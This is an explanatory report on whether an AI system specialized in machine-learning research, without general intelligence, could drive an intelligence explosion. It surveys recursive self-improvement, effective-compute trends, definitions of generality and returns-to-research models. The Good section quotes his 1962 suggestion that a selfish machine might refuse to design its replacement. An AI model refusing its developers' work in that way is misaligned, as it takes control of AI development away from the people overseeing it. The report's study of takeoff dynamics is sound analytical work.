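# Could AI systems specialized in AI research drive an intelligence explosion without general intelligence?

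## How AI systems are built and what an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress fit into months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s and originally involved a machine that outdoes people at every kind of thinking. AI companies are now automating their own research, which raises the possibility of a narrower system that beats every human at machine-learning research but is poor at most other things, such as law, medicine, running a business or fixing a pipe. Such a specialist would lack general intelligence, meaning the ability to perform or quickly learn a wide range of tasks at human level or above. This report examines whether it could still set off an intelligence explosion.

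### How developers make a model

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text (or images, or sound) and produces more of it. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine its output for a given input. Developers find these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. Training today has two main stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer cuts an enormous body of text into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Genewein, Franklin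 and colleagues (2026) trace the current wave of AI progress to this method in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. Because the text covers nearly everything people write about, a pretrained model learns some chemistry, some Portuguese and some contract law, whether or not the developer intends it.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Human raters or another model can supply the score. For some tasks a computer can work it out alone, for example by running a program's tests or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. A task is checkable if its result can be scored in this way, quickly, cheaply and without human judgement. In a sceptical essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,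 Salvaggio (2026) credits reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with several recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics. He adds that doing well on these tasks does not show that a model is advancing in the other ways needed to improve AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey based on 1,250 papers, reports a pattern consistent with his caution, in which training models on material they generate themselves works where answers are checkable and degrades where they are not.

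A model on its own answers once and stops. For a job that takes hours, developers place it inside a program that lets it run code, read the results, keep notes and try again. Chen and colleagues call this program the harness, and the model working inside it an agent. When people talk about AI systems "doing research", they nearly always mean agents.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Better models come from more compute, better algorithms, and more or better data. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware has multiplied the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades, and that spending on compute has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year over the last decade. Together, these trends have let the compute used in the largest training runs grow about fourfold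 each year.

Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. The classic measure of this progress is the compute that a state-of-the-art method needs to match the score of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. That amount has fallen by a factor of about 3 a year, and one estimate of the yearly gain for modern models is a factor of about 6. Most of the gain comes from accumulated small changes, with only a few breakthroughs among them.

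A gain in efficiency has the same effect as adding more chips, so Genewein and colleagues multiply the factors into one growth rate for "effective compute" (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25), which they round down to 10 times a year. They warn that every factor is uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply a bit under half of the growth if they improve threefold a year, and a bit over half if they improve sixfold.

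Data is harder to put on the same scale. Models have grown faster than the supply of new human writing worth training on, a problem often called the data wall. One way around it is to have AI systems generate the data. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, reached superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by training on the results of its own play. Results with text are mixed. Repeatedly training models on their own raw output makes performance plateau or decline, but filtering the output, or using extra compute to improve it before reuse, has worked better.

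AI research, in the broad sense, is all the work of making AI systems better: ideas, code, experiments, data, evaluation and decisions about what to try. It directly improves algorithms and, increasingly, data. Growth in chips, electricity and money depends mostly on other kinds of work.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had been a codebreaker alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, gave the idea its name. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes three sentences, and it comes apart into these steps:

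1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

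The definition in step 1 covers every intellectual activity, including diplomacy and literary criticism, but the inference in steps 2 and 3 depends only on the machine's ability at design. A machine that excelled only at design would therefore seem to be enough.

That would be too hasty, because the broad definition also spares Good from arguing two points. First, if designing machines depends on other abilities, such as judging people or knowing some physics, his machine has those too. Second, because the line of machines starts with one that is superior all round, he doesn't have to show that a *narrow* designer could produce an all-round successor. Without the word "all" in the definition, both points would need their own arguments.

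The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave such an argument its form in *The Singularity*, which restates Good's reasoning without any notion of intelligence. Let G be any capacity that can be compared between systems, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that system x can build into another system. G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if every further gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in G′. Suppose the first system has δ times the G of its human makers. It can then build one with at least δ times its own G, and the nth system has at least δⁿ times the human level. With δ = 1.1, the systems reach 100 times the human level by the 49th generation.

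The second capacity, H, is whatever people care about. If enough G always brings more H, then H explodes along with G. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability. For an AI system specialized in AI research, G is skill at that research and H is general intelligence.

This is a conditional claim that holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, unwillingness or active prevention. Whether any real capacity amplifies itself in the required way is an empirical question. Chalmers describes the obvious way it could fail to, which is that each gain leads to a smaller one. A 10% gain might yield only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The capacity would then level off about 21% above its starting point instead of exploding.

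### What counts as an explosion, and as recursion

Effective compute that grows tenfold every year is already growing exponentially, so an explosion has to mean something more. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good wrote that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. Current usage is similar. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses the standard of years of progress compressed into months or less.

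Either a single jump to a much higher rate of progress or a rate that keeps rising would meet that standard. Chalmers illustrates the second case with an old calculation about computing speed. If human-level machines design the chips and take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S shape long before that point, and say nobody knows where the curve would bend for automated AI research.

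The acceleration comes from recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The phrase suggests a program that edits its own source code, and such programs exist. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a research agent that proposes changes to its own code, tests the altered versions on a set of AI research tasks, and keeps those that score best on evaluations hidden from it. Each version it keeps then does the editing in the next round.

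But the loop does not need a program of this kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a feedback process in technological development that can run through a system of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres. A company whose current model helps its staff train the next one is running such a loop, even if no model changes its own weights. Good described both versions in 1962. His main proposal was to teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. As an afterthought, he suggested letting the machine improve itself, in case it was selfish and refused to design its replacement.

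AI help with AI development does not always count as recursive self-improvement. Under the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), it counts if a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. An agent that finds a faster training method passes if that method yields a model that is better at the next piece of research, while an agent that makes a chatbot more polite probably fails. Some writers use a much stricter definition. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Under the looser definition, recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, and people can remain involved.

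As of late 2026, AI systems are strongest in code and mathematics, which have many tasks whose results can be checked. Developers report that AI speeds up their research, though Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November that it is hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Four questions in place of one

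Good could infer an intelligence explosion in a single step because his definition had already settled everything else. For an AI specialized in AI research, there are four separate questions, and a "no" to each has different implications.

1. Can a specialist do AI research at all? Writing and testing code is part of the job. So is research taste, the skill of choosing questions and predicting which experiments will pay off. If that skill rests on broad knowledge and judgement, a system that lacks them will also be a mediocre researcher, and the idea of a specialist researcher collapses.

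2. Could anyone train a specialist without making it general? Today's recipe starts with text about everything, and training on some tasks can improve performance on others, an effect called transfer. Should the answer be no, an intelligence explosion remains possible, but a general system would be driving it.

3. Would the loop continue if the specialist cannot do the rest of the work? Somebody has to make chips, build power plants, raise money and collect data from the physical world. People could go on doing all of this at human speed. The loop might then slow to their pace, or it might get a long way on better algorithms alone.

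4. Would the specialist's products be general? Here Chalmers makes a helpful observation. G need not bring H in the same system, since it is enough that G brings the capacity to *create* systems with H. The people who built AlphaZero could not play Go at its level. A specialist that knows little law or medicine might likewise build a system that knows both. It might also turn out a long line of ever better machine-learning researchers, each as narrow as the last.

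## What "narrow" and "general" mean for a machine researcher

Whether a specialist researcher is possible depends partly on what it lacks. A machine can be narrow in at least four respects:

- training, if its developers used material or tasks from only a few fields;
- knowledge, if it holds few facts about anything outside those fields;
- skill, if it performs well on only a few kinds of task;
- physical action, if it cannot do things in the world, such as running a chemistry experiment or replacing a faulty chip.

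A system can be narrow in some of training, knowledge, skill and physical action but broad in others. A language model that has processed every medical textbook has broad medical knowledge but may still be a poor doctor. A model trained only on code and mathematics might reason well about contracts, which would make it narrower in training than in skill. Any system that works only through text is narrow in physical action, even if it knows a lot about physical tasks such as plumbing. The specialist researcher is by definition narrow in knowledge, skill and physical action, but its training could be narrow or broad.

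A general system that is used for only one job is still general. For example, the models behind AI companies' research agents can also explain tax law. Genewein and colleagues describe a variant in which a general system gets extra training in one specialty and then runs as a large number of copies. These copies would usually keep much of what the original learned from broad pretraining, so if they set off an intelligence explosion, that would be little evidence that a narrow system could. The only way to tell whether a system is narrow or general is to test it on other work.

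### Universal intelligence

Two formal accounts of generality have shaped the debate, and they treat the specialist researcher quite differently. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a one-sentence definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward (a number between 0 and 1), the agent replies with an action, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. With a little imagination, nearly any game, puzzle or job fits this description. The agent's universal intelligence is then

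Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The terms are as follows:

- π is the agent, a rule that turns the history so far into the next action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
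- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. An agent's exact score is also impossible to calculate, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave building a test to later work.

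"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" scores an agent by the reward it earns across all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue earns nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, so it carries little weight, and the machine does badly in every other environment. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

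Unlike Deep Blue, an AI that specializes in machine-learning research could score high on Υ, even if it were hopeless as a lawyer. The ability to spot simple patterns in unfamiliar environments dominates the sum, and a system that designs learning algorithms would probably be good at that. It could write a small learner for the environment it faces and act on the learner's output. This would count in full, because the formula puts no limits on what goes on inside the agent. Excellence at machine-learning research would itself add almost nothing to Υ, because the field takes far more bits to describe than chess does. Ignorance of law and medicine would barely lower the score for the same reason.

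That shows how far the measure is from the tasks people care about, and I would not take it as a reason to call the specialist general in the everyday sense. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, mention that the measure could be repaired by restricting the tasks to those of current and future human interest, or by giving such tasks more weight. The specialist's score would then fall because it knows no law. However, a strict restriction invalidates many of the mathematical guarantees that make the theory attractive.

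### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill, because developers can produce any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

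Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some set of tasks, which he calls the scope. With the notation simplified, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))].

Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is the level of performance that counts as solving it. Generalization difficulty, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of a working solution that is still missing given the system's starting state and the simplest solution to the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution already in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system takes in during training. The expectation averages over the possible courses of training, and a course in which the system never reaches the required skill adds zero.

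Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both. One needed priors and experience that add up to 0.5, while the other needed 1.0. Their ratios are 0.8 and 0.4, so on this task the first is twice as intelligent. (The numbers are invented. The formula rests on the same uncomputable notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's.)

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. Local generalization means handling new examples of a known task, such as recognizing cats in unseen photographs. Broad generalization means handling unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks, such as driving or housework. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new kinds of task, and he reserves "generality" for the version that covers the range of human experience. The specialist researcher fits the broad category, because AI research keeps producing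 unforeseen situations within a single domain.

On this account a system can be highly intelligent over a small scope. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) starts from the same definition but concludes that being more intelligent always means being more generally intelligent, because an efficient learner can turn to a broader range of skills. That follows only if efficiency carries over between fields. A machine could learn new training methods from a few examples and still learn chemistry slowly, and Chollet's formula would score it high over the first scope and low over the second. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's paper, doubts that the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency. Chollet does not claim that it does, and presents his definition as one useful definition among many.

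### Are people general?

Both accounts also leave room for doubt about how general human intelligence is. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain handles information from the human senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as high as people on their measure. Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but remarkably bad at finding the longest one.

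Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who is poor at chess compared with programs that are no longer hard to write. They argue that people call him good only because they measure him against other people. In their view, evolution equipped humans to adapt very well within a limited range of tasks, and people feel general because they cannot see the tasks outside that range.

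Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

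"AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" argues that the field should give up the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It proposes aiming instead for a system that could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Such a system would be judged by how quickly it learns new skills. The paper expects specialized systems to reach this goal, because an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins should not also have to do housework. It relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no algorithm beats the others on average over all possible problems. Chollet's objection seems right to me that the theorem treats every conceivable problem as equally likely, while the problems that arise in this universe are far from equally likely. The paper's practical evidence is better. AlphaFold succeeded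 at predicting protein shapes because it was designed and trained for that one task, and training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. When tasks share an underlying structure, though, training on several of them can help.

The paper gives less support to the idea of a specialized AI researcher than its title suggests. If people are specialists and people do AI research, then the work cannot require universal ability. But the people who do it can also learn to drive, negotiate a lease and comfort a friend, and the argument doesn't show that a far narrower system could do AI research. A Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would also be very broad, since it must be able to learn to beat people at everything they do.

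### The systems that writers have imagined

Much of the literature avoids the word "general" and describes a system by the work it can take over. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, describes many separate AI services that together automate AI development without any single general agent. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, sets out milestones that include a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. The term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", comes from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, an essay by Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The table uses Genewein and colleagues'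 definition of AGI. Its last column is mostly inferred from the definitions rather than stated in them.

| System | What it must be able to do | What it need not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI research services (Drexler) | Each service does one task in AI development, and together they cover the whole | Any one service need not do another's task |
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | The job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | Choose research questions |
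| Superhuman AI researcher (AI 2027) | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | Practise law or medicine, unless AI research turns out to need them |
| ASARA (Eth and Davidson) | Every task in AI research and development, so that it could replace any remote worker in that area at a leading AI company | Manufacture chips or do other hands-on work |
| PASTA (Karnofsky) | Essentially all human activities needed to speed up science and technology, including experiments | Work that does not feed into science and technology; be a single system |
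| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks, at roughly the level of the median person | Reach expert level in any particular field |

The rows are ordered roughly from narrow to broad, not from weak to strong. The median person cannot do machine-learning research, so a system could meet the definition in the last row and still be useless for the work in the third. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, but their definition does not require AI research to be one of them.

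Some of these job descriptions are also wider than they look. The word "remote" excludes physical work from what ASARA must do, but an AI company's remote workers may include people who manage teams or judge whether a chatbot's answer would help a worried parent. A comment in the forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* reads the AI 2027 milestones in the same demanding way. On that reading, a superhuman AI researcher must beat all human researchers at every part of the job, including whichever part would otherwise hold up the rest, so the milestone requires broad judgement if any part of the job does.

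The word "all" matters just as much for PASTA. In a later post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky concedes that automating 99% of the work might have far less effect than automating everything. He replies that fully automating a small set of activities, such as making computers, solar panels, robots and space probes, could be enough. That set is still much wider than machine-learning research.

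### Three test cases

The first awkward case for these definitions is a program search that needs a human-written scorer. A person writes code that grades candidate programs, and the search generates variants, keeps those with the best grades and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works along these lines. Such a search can work on problems from mathematics to chip design, as long as somebody supplies a scorer each time. Both formal accounts treat the scorer as given. For Legg and Hutter the reward comes with the environment, and for Chollet the scoring function is part of the task. Every solution the search finds would count in its favor under both accounts, though Chollet's formula might mark it down for the amount of trial and error. Neither account measures the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which is a large part of research taste. A system could therefore do well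 on either account and still lack this ability, which every research group needs. I would call this search a powerful tool for research rather than a specialist researcher, unless it could also write its own scorers and tell when one of them was misleading.

Deleting knowledge from a general system doesn't by itself produce a specialist. A language model whose developers removed all biology and history from its training text would be narrow in training and, at first, in knowledge. The gap would barely affect its score on Legg and Hutter's measure. On Chollet's account the gap might even help, because a model earns almost no credit for answering a biology question if it already knew the biology, but can earn a good deal if it starts out ignorant and works out the answer from a textbook. Quick learning also counts towards general intelligence under the definition, so if the model can read a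 few chapters and then do reasonably well in an exam, it was ignorant of biology without being narrow in ability. Experiments with filtered training data offer some evidence on whether this happens in practice.

The last case is a human researcher who invents learning methods but cannot learn a new field herself. Her methods have produced programs that diagnose disease and translate Finnish. She has failed first-year chemistry three times and cannot learn a foreign language. Most people would say she is not a generalist, but this is less clear under the formal accounts. If Legg and Hutter's agent includes the computer on her desk, she can build a program for each new environment and let it choose the actions, so she scores well. In Chollet's formalism, an "intelligent system" is whatever produces programs that perform tasks, so Finnish falls within her scope even though she does not speak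 it.

### Generality at one remove

Her case underlies a common-sense argument against the idea of a narrow machine researcher. Machine learning is the study of how to make systems learn, so whoever masters it can make a system that learns any field. On this view, a specialist researcher is already general through the systems it can build, whether or not it knows any chemistry itself.

Chollet gives this view some support. He holds that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only when the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. Machine-learning research looks like a good candidate for such a task. He also attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the engineers who wrote it, and an AI specialized in AI research would be doing those engineers' job.

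But his account of chess also supplies the objection. In the 1970s many people thought chess would require the full range of rational thought, because human players plan, evaluate and learn as they play. Machines won by shortcuts that involved very little of this and carried over only to similar board games. AI research might have shortcuts too. Much as Deep Blue played expert chess without much general reasoning, a system could become superhuman at lowering the prediction error of language models, or at raising scores on a fixed set of tests, without being able to set up training for a field its developers had not prepared.

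So the claim is true of some possible specialists and false of others, depending on how much other people have to supply. Making a model that practises law takes legal texts, a way to tell good advice from bad, and some idea of what lawyers are for. A machine researcher that could find and judge all this unaided could fairly be called general, if only through the systems it builds. If it needed lawyers to provide the examples and the grades, only the machine and the lawyers together would be general. General intelligence also includes learning *quickly*. A fresh training run for each new task is slow compared with a person who learns the task in an afternoon, although three months of training would still be faster than a law degree. One could test a specialist by giving it raw documents from an unfamiliar field, a fixed budget and no scorer, then measuring how good a system it builds and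 how soon, though even with a perfect result the specialist itself would remain ignorant of the field.

To find out whether a narrow system could start an intelligence explosion, we have to choose the tasks that count towards generality before looking at what AI research needs. Law, medicine, running a business and plumbing would do for a start. If it then turned out that no machine could excel at AI research without also being a decent lawyer, that would be a discovery about AI research. Without such a list, the choice of definition can decide the answer. If general intelligence means whatever AI research requires, every machine that can do AI research is general, so a narrow system cannot start an explosion. But a narrow explosion looks quite likely if "narrow" describes any system that spends all its time on AI research, even one that is skilled in many other fields.

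## The argument that automating AI research alone is enough

Good's argument started from a machine that outdoes people at every kind of thinking. A newer argument starts from much less. It holds that AI only has to take over AI research, because research at machine speed would soon deliver everything else. Its supporters word it in different ways, but it comes down to six premises:

1. Better software drives much of AI progress. (Software here means everything except the chips: algorithms, data, training methods and the programs around a model.)
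2. Finding better software is intellectual work that people do at a computer.
3. An AI system can master this work without mastering other kinds of work.
4. Once one system has mastered it, the developer can run a vast number of copies.
5. The copies improve software faster than further improvements get harder to find.
6. The improved systems are better in general, and not only at AI research.

The argument would need premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 even if the AI researcher were fully general. Premises 3 and 6 support the claim that a narrow system is enough. If premise 3 were false, a general system would have to start the explosion, and if premise 6 were false, the specialist's successors would stay as narrow as it is.

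### A job that needs no robots

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He was answering people who doubt that AI will change the world quickly and who often point to robotics, or to the laboratory work and human trials that biology requires.

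He gives several reasons for thinking this job is feasible to automate. AI researchers work entirely on computers. Their work follows a fairly simple cycle of reading papers, thinking of a question, running an experiment, interpreting the result and starting again. AI companies also know the job well because their own employees do it, and automating it would help them against their competitors.

Aschenbrenner adds that some of the biggest breakthroughs of the past decade were simple. One was to rescale the numbers inside a network so that they stay in a steady range. Another was to add a layer's input back to its output. A third was to correct a mistake in earlier estimates of how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. These examples are good evidence that the coding is easy to automate, but weaker evidence that research taste is, because an idea that takes one line to write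 can still be hard to pick out from thousands that fail.

He estimated the number of copies from the chips he expected developers to have by 2027, the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. At 2024 prices, an hour on one A100 cost about a dollar, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The fleet could therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals the output of nearly 170 million people, which he rounded up to 200 million. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of 100 million human researchers.

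The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a machine's token is worth as much as a person's. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first automated researchers need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson do not expect this to last, because the same work gets cheaper to run each year. GovAI's September paper estimates that one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more on its present compute, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

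Copies would have other advantages over a large human staff. A company could train one AI researcher and duplicate it instead of hiring and teaching millions of people, and each copy could learn from every experiment the others ran. Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up algorithmic progress only about tenfold, mainly because experiments also need compute. At that rate, a decade of progress would fit into one year.

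Aschenbrenner still expects the automated researcher to be a general system. The chapter's title begins with "AGI", and he expects systems that can replace any remote worker and are as intelligent as the smartest people. He does think their abilities will be uneven. By the time a system reaches human level at its worst research skill, it will be far beyond human level at skills that are easier to train, such as coding. But he argues only that AI research will be automated before some other kinds of work, such as biology, which is a weaker claim than premise 3. The first system to do AI research well could also know a great deal about law and medicine.

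Evidence since 2024 supports his claim about the job more than it supports a narrow version of the argument. According to Anthropic figures cited by GovAI, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic was measuring its own work, and the same paper notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Still, the figures strengthen premise 2, since AI systems now do much of this work. They provide little evidence about premise 3, because those systems are general models.

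In support of premise 6, Aschenbrenner expects automated AI research to quickly remove any limits that stop the first systems from doing other intellectual jobs. He expects the same for robotics, with a delay of a few years at most. He thinks the hardware is progressing well and the main obstacle is that robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, which better learning algorithms, simulation and artificial data could make up for. These are expectations about what good researchers could achieve, and he gives no example of a system that is weak in a field building one that is strong in it.

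### Many tools instead of one researcher

Drexler reached a similar conclusion five years earlier, but his argument does not depend on copying a single automated researcher. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes AI development as a set of loosely coupled tasks, none of which requires "universal competence". Designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark, searching for a good network design and laying out a chip take different skills, so a different tool could handle each.

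The loop then runs through the whole collection of tools. Suppose one tool finds a better training algorithm. Developers use it to retrain the tool that searches for network designs, and the retrained tool finds a design that they build into the next version of all the others. No tool has to understand the whole process. In a talk at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference, Drexler distinguished this process, in which the stock of AI technology improves, from the classic picture of an agent striving to become more intelligent.

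Early forms of such tools existed when Drexler wrote. In 2017, researchers published programs that tuned the settings of a training run and found new network designs and new rules for adjusting a network's weights. People still had to define the range of options to search. Drexler expected this task, along with fundamental innovations, to depend on human insight for some time. He thought that even partial automation could speed up research a lot, because much of research consists of testing and combining small ideas.

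Drexler argues that automation could eventually cover all of AI research. His first premise is that advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task bit by bit. The parts of AI research that machines cannot yet do are human tasks, so it will become possible to automate them too. The conclusion follows, but the first premise already assumes that AI technology as a whole can learn to do anything people do. Drexler uses the argument to show that no single *system* has to be general, but it does not resolve the doubt that AI can get far without broad abilities.

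Premise 3 looks easier to defend in this form, since nobody has to build one machine that masters the whole job. But the collection of tools may not be narrow as a whole. Drexler's list of development tasks includes interpreting what people ask for, modelling their concerns and assessing user feedback, so a set of tools that covered all of it would need a lot of knowledge about people. He separates these tasks from basic research on algorithms, network designs and training methods. Basic research could run quickly in an inner loop with little human guidance, and building applications is outside that loop. A collection that did only basic research could be narrow as a whole if people or other tools chose its goals and fitted the results together.

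Drexler also has a distinctive version of premise 6. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, so in his view a set of development tools can have it even if they build only specialized systems, such as a translator or an aircraft designer, on request. This generality belongs partly to the clients, who provide the requests and much of the feedback, just as the lawyers had to supply examples and grades for the machine.

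The AI tools of 2017 were specialized, but now one general language model, adapted by instructions or further training, writes code, summarizes papers and produces training data. Companies do split research among many agents with separate tasks, much as Drexler described, but most of these agents run on models with broad knowledge. His arrangement therefore works in practice, but this doesn't show that it would work with narrow systems.

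### How returns to research decide the outcome

If AI does all the software research and the number of chips stays fixed, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Eth and Davidson use a simple model to show how these two effects compete. In the model, AI researchers write papers that make it possible to run each researcher with less computing power.

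At the start, the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. Each takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even an endless series of them would take only eight months in total. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating on fixed hardware.

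The returns to research, written r, turn this into a formula. They measure how many times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research effort to date. Let S be the level of software and C the cumulative research effort, so that S grows in proportion to C^r. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. For S to double, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Since the total has grown by that factor each time, every doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
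3. If research speed is proportional to S, that research proceeds twice as fast as during the previous doubling.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

When r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, times as long as the one before, and the total time converges to 1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/3)), or about 4.85, times the length of the first doubling. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so progress slows. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes one month.

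| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a factor of about 1,000) | Time for any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | No limit |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months | 4.85 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

The result of infinite progress in five months comes from holding r constant. There is a limit to what software can achieve on a given set of chips, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should lie just above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research. They roughly estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. When Eth and Davidson wrote, developers were already using close to 10^26 operations to train the largest models, so far more efficient learning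 methods may be possible.

The formula also ignores duplicated work. Ten researchers working for one month usually achieve less than one researcher working for ten months, because the ten try some of the same things. Accounting for this brings every case closer to steady exponential growth.

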